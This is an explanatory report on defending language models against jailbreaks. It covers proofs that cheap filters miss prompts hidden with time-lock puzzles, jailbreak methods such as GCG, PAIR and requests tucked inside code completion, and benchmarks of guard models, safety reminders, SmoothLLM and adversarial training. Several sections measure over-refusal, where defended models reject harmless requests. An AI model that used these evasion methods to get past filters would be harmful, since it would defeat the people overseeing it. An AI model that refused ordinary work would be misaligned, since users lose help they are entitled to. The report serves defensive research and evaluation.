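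*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) extends the argument from programs to knowledge in general. Facts can be combined, and many have both good and bad uses, so a person may infer dangerous information from a series of permitted answers. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that proper defences will "inevitably sacrifice utility for benign users". A provider could look for patterns across a user's conversations, but would then have to store and analyse more private data. It could also accept only pre-approved requests and answers, but they point out that this would make the model little more than a large lookup table.

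### Why detection is no easy substitute for robustness

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that a robust detector of altered images can be turned into a robust classifier, though many researchers had hoped that detection would be easier. The detector gives each image either a label or a rejection. It is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels the original image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within that distance. Any such detector can be used to build a classifier that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ and never rejects an image.

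If the detector labels the image, the classifier uses that label. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches within distance $\varepsilon/2$ for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search must succeed, because the unaltered original is within range and the detector accepts it. The image it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2$ from the altered image, which is at most $\varepsilon/2$ from the original, so the image found is within $\varepsilon$ of the original, where every label the detector gives is correct. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

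Researchers can use the proof to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible, although this search would take far too much computation to give a practical classifier for a neural network. One detector for CIFAR-10 supposedly achieved 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9, which would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that distance. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the results of 12 implied classifiers far better than any known. Most of their designers had tested only fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

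The construction needs no extra training data, so limits that hold for every classifier also apply to detectors facing changes twice as large. These limits include the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved and the data requirement that Schmidt and colleagues found. A designer cannot avoid them by adding an option to reject inputs, unless very heavy computation can replace data. Tramèr knew of no way to do that but did not prove it impossible. For chatbots the result is only suggestive, because it requires a measure of distance, and researchers have not agreed on one for text.

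### Filters much cheaper than the model

A filter is most attractive when it adds little computation. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that a filter much faster than the model it guards can miss harmful prompts that the model can decode. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. The solution to the puzzle they use is

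$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,\qquad n=pq$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large secret primes. Someone who knows only $n$ must square $r$, square the result, and continue $t$ times. The creator knows $p$ and $q$, and can first replace the enormous exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. If $t$ is a billion and $n$ has 2,048 bits, the creator needs a few thousand multiplications. Everyone else needs a billion squarings, and extra processors do not help because each squaring depends on the one before.

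In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request using the puzzle's solution as the key, and makes the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose each next word. The attacker replaces those numbers with the disguised bits, and the model writes a prompt that looks ordinary and harmless. The guarded model recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can do little better than chance at telling this prompt from an ordinary one.

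In the proof, someone has built the guarded model to decode such prompts. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress in *Lecture 18*, notes from an MIT lecture by Gluch, that the theorem does not show any particular deployed model to be vulnerable. It matters most to an outside auditor who has to filter a model without knowing how it works. A developer who trained the model honestly has less reason to fear this exact attack.

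Ball and colleagues have a separate result for filters on a model's answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. It assumes that detecting the harm in an answer takes more computation than the filter can perform. This might be true of a complex business plan whose consequences emerge slowly, but not of a dangerous recipe that any expert would recognise.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) also reports experiments with 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, let through 34% of the prompts in plain text and 66% to 88% when they were written in simple codes. ShieldGemma, with 2 billion parameters, let through 79% in plain text and 78% to 92% in code. Small filters can evidently miss text that a larger model could decode. However, the experiments do not test the theorem,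 because these codes are easy to undo and look nothing like ordinary prompts.

### The cryptographic assumption after the results of 2026

The 2025 proof assumes that nobody can find a shortcut for repeated squaring without knowing the factors of $n$. It does not assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not by itself make it practical to factor large numbers. Factoring methods that take less than exponential time have existed for decades, and engineers have responded by using larger numbers.

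The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 are harder to assess because the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the affected algorithms. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Bloomingbit that month, the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard that, like the 2025 proof, depends on the difficulty of factoring. A fast method of factoring would defeat the proof, because a filter could then use the creator's shortcut.

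The general result might hold even then, because other time-lock puzzles rely on learning with errors, a different mathematical problem that researchers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. In 2025, Ball and colleagues left open whether their proof would work with every kind of time-lock puzzle. The 2026 version relies more generally on the existence of time-lock puzzles and one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Neither event of 2026 is known to rule these out. If either eventually did, the proof would fail, but that would not make filters that use little compute reliable.

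### How much computing a filter needs

A filter that uses 1% as much computation as the main model adds 1% to the computation for each request, while one that uses as much as the model doubles it. In 2026, Ball and colleagues concluded that filtering requires resources "comparable" to the model's own and access to its internals. If that is right, a complete external filter would add around 100% to the computation.

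Their theorem supports a weaker conclusion. If the model takes about $t$ steps, the theorem rules out filters that take far fewer than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, where $\varepsilon$ is now some constant between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would apply to filters limited to well under a million steps. A filter that used 10% as many steps as the model would take 100 billion, so the theorem would not exclude it.

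External filters that use very little compute are therefore limited in what they can guarantee, but no proof shows that a defence must double the computing bill. A filter as powerful as the model it guards would not ensure safety either, since Marinov and Fitzgerald note that it could itself be vulnerable to attack. The limit also does not apply to low-compute probes that read the guarded model's activations, because they reuse computation the model has already done.

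### Attacks that exist and attacks that people find

An attack that provably exists may still be too long, too expensive or too hard to find. If each attempt costs one cent and succeeds once in ten million tries, an attacker can expect to spend $100,000 on one success. Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing can raise the effort an attack requires above what an attacker is willing to spend. An incomplete defence can then be worth its cost.

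This reply is weaker when an attacker can reuse a successful attack. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can spread the effort of the search over many requests or sell the method. Attacks like those Wolf and colleagues describe may also not be rare. They prove that most sufficiently long prompts sampled from the bad component will work, and their disagreeable copy of Llama 2 was a good enough substitute for that component. In Ball and colleagues' construction, the prompt is quick to create, but it is hard to find a model that will decode and obey it. None of the proofs shows how much effort it takes to break a particular commercial system, which can be measured only by attacking that system.

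### Why formal verification is too expensive

Testing can cover only some possible inputs. Formal verification aims to prove that a system has a given property for every input in a defined set. In principle, one could verify an image classifier by checking every permitted change to an image, but there are far too many. Text has the same problem, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

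Verification programs calculate the range of values that each part of a network can produce, so they don't have to check inputs one at a time. Exact methods may have to consider separate cases for each unit that could be either on or off, and fifty such units can produce about a quadrillion combinations. Faster methods approximate the ranges, but the approximations widen from layer to layer and may become too loose to prove anything. Large language models have many layers and billions of weights, and their attention layers multiply varying quantities together, which makes tight ranges even harder to calculate. Vassilev and colleagues count poor scalability and computing cost among the main limitations of formal verification.

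Requiring guarantees can also reduce measured performance. For CIFAR-10 images with pixel changes of up to 4/255, Tramèr gives about 79% as the best robust accuracy under known attacks, but only 39% for a classifier whose robustness was mathematically certified. Those networks were tiny compared with a chatbot, and "correct label" is a much simpler property than "harmless answer", which nobody has defined precisely.

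It is easier to specify what the ordinary software around a model may do. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls on that software because they can contain a harmful output without having to detect it.

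## Benchmarks of filters, safety prompts and repeated sampling

A developer can add many defences to a finished model without retraining it. To measure the drawbacks of such a defence, researchers run the same model on the same questions with and without it. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences this way on six small open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

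Zhang and colleagues tested over-refusal mainly with XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts worded like harmful ones and 200 harmful prompts. Asked in one safe prompt why black beans should never be president, a model given examples of refusals declined to answer, citing racial discrimination. The researchers also sent the models ordinary user requests from the Open Assistant collection. For three of the models, they measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems; on the health, law and mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam; and on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions.

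The harmful prompts are plain questions, not jailbreaks, so the results are better evidence of side effects than of protection from a determined attacker. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may react differently. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled whether each response was a refusal, and the researchers checked 200 of its labels by hand. Their counts of partial refusals are inconsistent (in one case full and partial refusals add up to 111%), so only the full refusals can be compared reliably.

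### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter blocks prompts that look unlike ordinary text. A language model reads the prompt and calculates how probable each token $x_i$ is, given the tokens before it. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the filter then computes

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If every token had a probability of 5%, the perplexity would be 20, and at 0.1% it would be 1,000. Some automated searches for jailbreaks add strings of nearly random tokens to a request. These strings have high perplexity, so a filter with a suitable threshold can catch them. The filter adds little computing time because reading a prompt is much faster than writing an answer. False positives are a bigger problem, because typing errors, code and rare names can also raise perplexity.

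In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the filter left scores on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro unchanged but fully refused 43% to 45% of the Open Assistant prompts. Without it, the models refused 2% to 3%. The rate hardly varied between models because the filter checks only the prompt. The exams were probably unaffected because their questions are long and carefully edited, whereas chat messages are often short and informal. In a short message, one unusual word can raise the average sharply.

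The filter also stopped almost none of the harmful XSTest prompts, which are in plain English. Mistral answered 28% of them without the filter and 27.5% with it, a difference of one prompt. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless suggest perplexity filters as a default for general-purpose assistants, because the filters preserve accuracy. Few companies would accept an assistant that rejected two-fifths of ordinary requests, so this advice makes sense only with a much more lenient threshold than the one tested.

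A perplexity filter does somewhat better against real jailbreaks. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested one against five attacks. It reduced attack success by 19% on average, but it also lowered the models' scores on AlpacaEval by 9%. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the tested system's answers to ordinary instructions over those of a reference model.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested a "perplexity filter" that looks for unusual characters and signs of encoded text but doesn't measure perplexity. It did not reduce attack success on either of the two defended models. It flagged none of 10 harmless prompts, but with a sample that small, its real false positive rate could be as high as 26%.

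### Guard models

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained to classify conversations as "safe" or "unsafe". Its prompt lists categories of harm, followed by the user's request, the main model's answer or both. If Llama Guard writes "unsafe", it also names the category, and the system sends a refusal instead of the answer.

With Llama Guard, which uses a long template, the Llama system in Zhang and colleagues' test processed 789 input tokens per request instead of 67. The extra tokens raise costs for customers who pay by the token, but the average response time stayed at about 12.4 seconds. A language model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time, so a long template and a one-word verdict add little delay.

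Xu and colleagues measured the overhead of several defences on their own hardware:

| Defence | Extra tokens | Extra memory | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 87 | none | 1.4 s |
| Llama Guard | 636 | 15.3 GB | 0.8 s |
| Hidden State Guard | 298 | 5.9 GB | 3.2 s |
| Aligner | 2,279 | 5.9 GB | 29.7 s |

Hidden State Guard reads a model's internal activations and blocks suspicious prompts before the main model answers. Aligner has a long delay because it is a second model that rewrites every answer, and its rewriting turned some correct answers into wrong ones. Llama Guard's main overhead is the memory needed to keep a second model loaded.

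How much protection a provider gets for that memory depends on the attack. On Mistral, Llama Guard prevented 99% of successes for an attack that optimises its prompts by automated search, but only 21% for an attack that spreads its request over several turns of conversation.

Xu and colleagues found little or no loss of accuracy from Llama Guard. Zhang and colleagues found large losses in two of the three MMLU-Pro subjects:

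| Model | Health, without and with Llama Guard | Law | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% → 15% | 31% → 9% | 48% → 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% → 14% | 24% → 9% | 26% → 26% |
| Qwen2 7B | 49% → 15% | 31% → 10% | 56% → 56% |

The two benchmarks disagree partly because they cover different subjects. Xu and colleagues tested logic, arithmetic, probability, calculus, graduate mathematics and questions about American football, but not health or law. The benchmarks agree on mathematics, which both cover. Questions on health and law often mention drugs, injuries and crimes, which a guard model might mistake for harmful content.

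False positives alone are unlikely to explain losses this large. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a model that guesses scores about 10%. To bring every model close to that level, Llama Guard would have had to block nearly all the questions, including those on diet or contracts. Yet with the same guard, the models refused only 2% to 3% of Open Assistant prompts. A safety reminder, which blocks nothing, also cut Llama's scores to 15% in health and 9% in law. The marking program may therefore have failed to recognise answers once a defence had changed their format. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the lost marks were refusals, which would show whether this happened.

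Measurements of Llama Guard's over-refusal differ even more. In *DOUBTPROBE*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared existing defences with their own on Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model. Llama Guard 3 refused 83% of the AlpacaEval prompts, and Llama Guard 4 refused 10%. Luo and Han found that a Llama Guard model with 8 billion parameters lowered AlpacaEval scores by only 4%, so it cannot have refused most of the prompts.

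A simple comparison helps to judge such results. If a system refused a share $r$ of all prompts at random, attack success would fall from $\alpha$ to

$$\alpha_{\text{random}}=\alpha(1-r)$$

In tests by Yin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 reduced average attack success from 24% to 8%, but refused 81% of harmless prompts across two test sets. Refusing prompts at random at that rate would have reduced attack success to about 4.5%. A classifier that does worse than chance has probably been set up wrongly, so the 81% is weak evidence about Llama Guard itself. Reports of how often this defence refuses harmless prompts should state the version, the template and the text it classified.

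### Safety reminders

A safety reminder is text in the prompt that instructs the model to behave responsibly and refuse harmful requests. The best-known version, Self-Reminder, needs no second model and added 35 to 51 tokens to each request in Zhang and colleagues' test. A reminder may also change the model's answers to requests unrelated to safety.

How well a safety reminder works depends on the safety training a model already has. Xu and colleagues tested a reminder against 13 attacks on Llama and found that it stopped between 62% and 100% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. On Mistral, which they consider less well trained for safety, the range was 0% to 78%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference with plain harmful prompts. The reminder cut the share that Llama answered from 7.5% to 3% and made almost no difference to Mistral. Qwen, Phi and DeepSeek answered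 slightly more of the prompts with the reminder than without it.

The evidence on accuracy also conflicts. Zhang and colleagues report that the reminder lowered Llama 3.1's score on GSM8K from 81% to 48%, but Mistral's by only one point. Xu and colleagues found no loss on arithmetic with the slightly older Llama 3. The wording of the reminder or the way each team marked the answers might explain the difference, but the choice of subject cannot, because both teams tested mathematics.

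In Niloy and Rahaman's tests, a reminder appeared to make models both safer and faster. Attack success fell from 50% to 10% on Mistral and from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1. Average response time fell from 4.2 to 3.4 seconds on Mistral and from 3.1 to 2.4 seconds on Llama.

Reading extra tokens cannot speed up a model. Niloy and Rahaman ran their tests one after another and attribute the difference to run order and warm-up, since a server may respond more slowly at first. Shorter answers are another possible cause. When Zhang and colleagues tested the reminder on Mistral, the average answer fell from 436 tokens to 328 and the response time from 12.3 to 9.2 seconds. Yin and colleagues reduced the effect of run order by warming up each system and interleaving the defences, though they timed only ten prompts.

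The safety result is also provisional. Each percentage is based on 20 attack prompts, and the judge counted most answers without a stock refusal phrase as successful attacks. It recognised "can't" only with a straight apostrophe, so at least 80 of the 472 "successes" across the whole study were refusals with curly apostrophes, 49 of them from Llama 3.1. Niloy and Rahaman did not measure how often the reminder made the models refuse harmless requests.

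### Self-examination

Some defences use a language model to check requests for harmful intent. In Self-Defend, an examiner model receives a copy of the request and is told to identify anything harmful in it. If the examiner finds something, the system refuses. Otherwise, the user receives the main model's answer. The examiner can be a second copy of the main model.

The extra delay depends on whether the two steps run at the same time:

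$$T_{\text{parallel}}=\max(T_{\text{answer}},T_{\text{check}})\qquad T_{\text{sequential}}=T_{\text{answer}}+T_{\text{check}}$$

Running them in parallel saves time but not computation. Yin and colleagues measured added delays of 2% and 7% for two versions of Self-Defend. The cost in utility can be far greater, as the results of Zhang and colleagues for Mistral show:

| Measure | Mistral alone | Mistral with Self-Defend |
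|---|---|---|
| Harmful XSTest prompts answered | 28% | 1% |
| Safe XSTest prompts fully refused | 0.4% | 80.8% |
| Open Assistant prompts fully refused | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 55% | 1% |
| IFEval accuracy | 51% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro law accuracy | 24% | 23% |
| Average response time | 12.3 s | 13.1 s |

Self-Defend prevented answers to 54 of the 200 harmful prompts, but it also caused refusals of 201 of the 250 safe ones. Most of the apparent benefit came from refusing so many prompts, since refusing 81% of them at random would have cut harmful answers from 28% to about 5%.

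The loss on GSM8K is striking because mathematics word problems are harmless. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether Mistral refused these problems or gave answers that the marking program could not read. A general tendency to refuse does not fully explain the loss, because the law score barely changed.

The same defence did much less damage to Llama, whose GSM8K score stayed at 81%. Llama answered 1.5% of harmful prompts, down from 7.5%, but refused 17% of safe XSTest prompts, up from 5%. On the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, Yin and colleagues found that Self-Defend refused only about 4% of harmless prompts. It reduced average attack success from 24% to 15% when checking for harmful content and to 9% when checking for harmful intent. Larger models are probably better at detecting harmful prompts, although the two studies also used different prompts.

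Intention Analysis, another form of self-examination, asks the model to state what the user wants and then answer with that in mind. It cut Mistral's GSM8K score from 55% to 1% but raised full refusals of Open Assistant prompts only from 2.0% to 2.8%, so most of the loss must have come from something other than over-refusal, such as wrong or unreadable answers. Self-Exam, which asks the model to check its finished answer, hardly affected accuracy but also did little for safety, reducing harmful answers from Mistral only from 28% to 26%.

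### Repeated sampling with SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM is a defense against attacks that depend on an exact string of characters. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and has the model answer every copy. The changes are meant to break the attack string but leave an ordinary question readable. SmoothLLM then checks whether most of the answers are refusals and returns an answer from the majority.

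Suppose that the attack still works on a share $a$ of the altered copies, independently of one another. With an odd number $N$ of copies, the chance that it wins the vote is

$$\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{k}a^k(1-a)^{N-k}$$

If $a$ is 30%, voting over five copies reduces the attack's chance of success to 16%, and voting over eleven reduces it to 8%. If $a$ is 70%, the same votes raise it to 84% and 92%. Voting strengthens whichever result is already more common, so SmoothLLM works poorly against a jailbreak written in ordinary language, which remains readable despite a few typing errors.

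SmoothLLM generates a complete answer for each copy of the prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it increased Llama's average output from 504 tokens to 3,016. Response time rose from 12.5 to 75.2 seconds, and energy use rose by a similar proportion. Across all six models, response time and energy use increased by roughly 480% to 530%, as if the system had run the model six times. A provider with spare processors could process the copies in parallel to shorten the wait, but would use about as much energy.

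SmoothLLM's random changes can also damage legitimate questions. Changing a digit turns one mathematics problem into another, while a legal question usually still makes sense with a misspelling. This fits the results for Llama, whose accuracy fell from 81% to 55% on GSM8K but did not change on MMLU-Pro law. SmoothLLM had little benefit on plain harmful prompts, as expected, because they contain no fragile attack string to break. Mistral answered 28% of them without SmoothLLM and 27.5% with it.

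In Yin and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-72B, SmoothLLM cut average attack success from 24% to 0.4% but made the model refuse 96% of harmless prompts. Refusing prompts at random at that rate would have cut attack success to about 1%. In Zhang and colleagues' test, by contrast, models with SmoothLLM refused no more than 5% of Open Assistant prompts.

Voting could produce such a difference from a modest change in settings. If heavier alterations cause the model to refuse 70% of the copies of a harmless prompt, a vote among eleven copies results in refusal 92% of the time. Yin and colleagues also measured a response time about 14 times that of the undefended model, which suggests that they ran more copies.

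A method that needs less computation alters the prompt only once, by asking a model to paraphrase it. But when Zhang and colleagues added paraphrasing, the share of harmful prompts that Llama answered rose from 7.5% to 31.5%, perhaps because the new wording disguised requests that the model had been trained to refuse. In Niloy and Rahaman's small test, paraphrasing cut attack success on Llama from 45% to 5% but raised it on Mistral from 50% to 60%. That rise is two prompts out of 20, so it could easily be chance.

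### How over-refusal tests can mislead

Researchers also use OR-Bench and OKTest, which, like XSTest, contain harmless requests that look suspicious. Typical users seldom write such prompts, so refusal rates on these tests do not estimate how often those users are refused, and can be too high or too low. For example, the perplexity filter refused 12% to 20% of safe XSTest prompts but more than twice that share of ordinary prompts.

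Evaluators who don't measure over-refusal, the refusal of safe prompts, can miss almost all the harm a design choice does. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that monitors a model's attention as the model writes and adjusts its internal activations. The full version blocked 97% of attacks on Llama and refused 1.4% of safe prompts. Without the part that averages the warning signal over time, the defence still blocked 94% of attacks but refused 83% of safe prompts. Monitoring slowed the model by only about 6%, so a speed test would not have revealed the problem either.

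Different measures of utility can also rank defences in opposite orders, as Luo and Han found when they combined defences. They tested three combinations on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The smallest consists of two input filters, Meta's PromptGuard and the guard model WildGuard. The largest has five filters and a safety reminder. The table gives their results for GPT-5.4-mini, with delays that they measured on Llama 3 8B:

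| Combination | Size of added models | Added delay | Reduction in attack success | Change in AlpacaEval score | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input filters | 7 billion parameters | none | 90% | −6.3% | 1.2% |
| Four filters | 35 billion | 0.5 s | 92% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| Five filters and a reminder | 43 billion | 2.2 s | 100% | +1.4% | 7.6% |

The two input filters look best on XSTest and worst on AlpacaEval, and the pattern was the same on Gemini. Luo and Han suggest that the reminder improved AlpacaEval scores by making the model's answers clearer, which would hide some of the harm from wrongful refusals. Without a defence, neither model refused any of the safe XSTest prompts, so all the measured over-refusal came from the added defences. Several of the older models in Zhang and colleagues' study, however, already refused 5% to 8% on their own.

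### Combining filters

When any one of several filters can block a request, their combined false positive rate lies between the highest individual rate and the sum of all the rates:

$$\max_i f_i\ \le\ f_{\text{combined}}\ \le\ \sum_i f_i$$

It is near the lower limit when the filters make the same mistakes. Combining filters is most worthwhile when they miss different attacks but wrongly flag the same harmless prompts.

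Luo and Han found one pair of filters close to this ideal. PromptGuard, with 86 million parameters, reduced attack success by 54% and AlpacaEval scores by 0.8%. A filter with 20 billion parameters reduced attack success by 70% and AlpacaEval scores by 6.7%. Together they reduced attack success by 82%, close to the 86% expected if they missed attacks independently. They reduced AlpacaEval scores by 7.0%, only slightly more than the larger filter did alone.

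Further filters brought smaller gains. Adding a perplexity filter to three others raised the reduction in attack success from 94.2% to 95.4%, while the AlpacaEval loss grew from 9.9% to 11.5%. The researchers had chosen all the attacks behind these figures by testing them on undefended models. An attacker who knew which filters were in place could design prompts to pass them.

Luo and Han selected their combinations using Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two old models that are easy to attack, because the best commercial models resisted nearly all the attacks in a pilot test. Using weaker models made differences between defences easier to see. On a model that already refuses most attacks, a filter would stop fewer additional attacks than the percentages suggest, but it would still refuse the same harmless requests.

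### Reasoning before answering

Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can train them to consider safety rules in these steps, a method called deliberative alignment. The model then generates extra reasoning tokens, even when a request is harmless. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Llama took about 0.025 seconds to write each token. At that speed, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would delay an answer by 25 seconds. Commercial providers have faster hardware but still pay for the computation.

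Xu and colleagues suggest that such reasoning helps explain why some newer models resist jailbreaks. Across 13 attacks, the average success rate was 17% against OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini and 23% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 62% against DeepSeek-V3. But they did not test this explanation, and other results in the comparison complicate it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not a reasoning model, did about as well as Claude, at 24%, while Qwen3-235B, which can reason, did as badly as DeepSeek. The companies also trained their models differently and may have added their own filters.

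Reasoning did not protect against every attack either. An attack that hid a harmful request inside an ordinary task, such as code completion, succeeded 69% of the time against o1-mini and 80% against Claude. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers have to run the same model with different amounts of it and keep everything else the same.

Luo and Han compared Llama Guard with GuardReasoner, a guard model of the same size that reasons before it gives a verdict. Both reduced attack success by 67%, but GuardReasoner lowered AlpacaEval scores by 8.3% and Llama Guard by 4.1%. The reasoning brought no measurable extra protection in this test, though the two guards also differ in their training. Luo and Han turned off reasoning in the protected models, so they did not measure how much a guard adds to a model that already reasons about safety.

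## Experiments that train models to resist attacks

Developers can train a model to resist attacks instead of adding a defence to a finished model. Adversarial training does this in a loop, much as it does for image classifiers. The training program takes a harmful request, searches for an attack that would make the current model comply, and adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway. Then it searches again, because the changed model may have new weaknesses.

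### Why searching for text attacks is expensive

With images, the search for an attack can follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. Text tokens can only be replaced whole, so a text search has to choose among about $10^{100}$ possible strings of just 20 tokens. The best-known automated search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements for individual tokens. It then runs the model on each candidate, keeps the best and makes a new shortlist. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that a single attack takes hundreds of thousands of model runs.

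R2D2, a 2024 method, was the first to make language models more robust by training on such attacks. It cut each search for an attack to five rounds, but each round still took 513 forward passes, in which the model processes text, and one backward pass, which calculates the gradient. Updating the weights once took 26 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor.

### Attacking embeddings and activations

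Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the search over text with an attack on the embeddings of the request. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), repeatedly moves the embeddings in the direction that makes a chosen harmful answer $\hat y$ more likely:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta_t)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $\delta_t$ the change after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ the step size and $f_\theta$ the probability that the model gives an answer. Ten steps are enough, each with one forward and one backward pass, so an attack takes about 1/128 of the passes that an attack in R2D2 needs. For a whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues counted 166 million passes with R2D2, 299 times as many as the roughly 553,000 with CAPO, a variant of CAT.

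Training on altered embeddings helped models resist text attacks, even though users can enter only real tokens. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded on 16 of 40 harmful requests against a Zephyr model trained with R2D2 and on 4 of 40 against one trained with CAT, which uses altered embeddings.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks the model's internal activations instead of its input text. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) attacked four layers at once. R2D2 needed about 700 times as many passes through the model as LAT, but only about 36 times as many hours of processor time, because a graphics processor can test many of R2D2's candidate texts in parallel. LAT still needed nine times as many passes as simply fine-tuning the model to refuse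 harmful requests.

These methods have largely replaced pure text search, but they do not always work as a substitute. *SecPO* (2026) found that training with six versions of the embedding attack always gave worse protection against prompt injection than training with a fixed set of text attacks. Some newer methods, such as MixAT, combine both kinds of attack. MixAT takes about as long to run as CAT, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026).

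### Balancing resistance and utility

To keep the model from simply refusing everything, the training objective has a second term that rewards useful answers. A typical version is

$$\min_\theta\ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\big]}_{\text{resisting attacks}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big]}_{\text{preserving utility}}$$

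The first term makes the harmful answer $\hat y$ less likely and a refusal $y$ more likely while the model is under attack. The second rewards a good answer $y_u$ to an ordinary request $x_u$. As in TRADES, one number sets the balance between the terms, and here a larger $\lambda$ favours utility. Many recent methods replace the second term with a penalty for drifting from the model's original answers to ordinary requests.

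In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) measured the effect of this weight on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. When they raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 2, the share of harmless prompts that the model answered rose from 41% to 94.5%, while attack success rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. Average accuracy on six standard tests changed only from 60.0% to 60.5%, so those tests gave almost no sign that the model refused most harmless prompts at $\lambda=0$.

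Standard tests can miss over-refusal because many omit the chat template, the markers that format a prompt as a conversation with a user. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the Zephyr model trained with R2D2 did well on such tests but refused "Tell me a story" when the template was used. It answered "Could you please tell me a story?", but it also answered harmful requests in the same polite form. The harmful examples in its training were mostly commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse commands, whether or not they were harmful.

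The choice of harmless requests matters just as much. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that LAT cut the success rate of GCG on Llama 3 8B from 20% to 1% and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 63.8% to 61.3%. They found almost no over-refusal. Coalson and Hong later tested LAT on the same base model with other prompts, as did Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*.

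| Harmless prompts | Tested by | Refused before LAT | Refused after LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4 in the style of harmful requests | Sheshadri and colleagues | 0% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | Coalson and Hong | 1% | 2% |
| Safe prompts that resemble harmful ones (XSTest) | Coalson and Hong | 2% | 40% |
| Safe prompts that resemble harmful ones (OR-Bench) | Chen, Wang and colleagues | 10% | 38% |

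The trained models may differ slightly between teams, but Coalson and Hong ran the second and third tests on the same model. Most users would rarely notice the change, but a nurse, a crime novelist or a security researcher might encounter it every day.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, used training to redirect a model's internal representations of harmful answers, so that it cannot continue such an answer once it has started one. The method does not require a search for attacks, because the harmful answers that jailbreaks produce have similar representations, however much the jailbreaks differ.

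The training program compares the activations $r_{\text{new}}$ of the model in training with the activations $r_{\text{orig}}$ of the original model, and minimises

$$c_s\max\big(0,\cos(r_{\text{orig}}(x_s),r_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\|r_{\text{orig}}(x_r)-r_{\text{new}}(x_r)\|_2$$

For harmful text $x_s$, the first term pushes the new activations until they are perpendicular to the old ones. For ordinary text $x_r$, the second term keeps the new activations close to the old ones. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both. Each step only requires running both versions of the model on both kinds of text.

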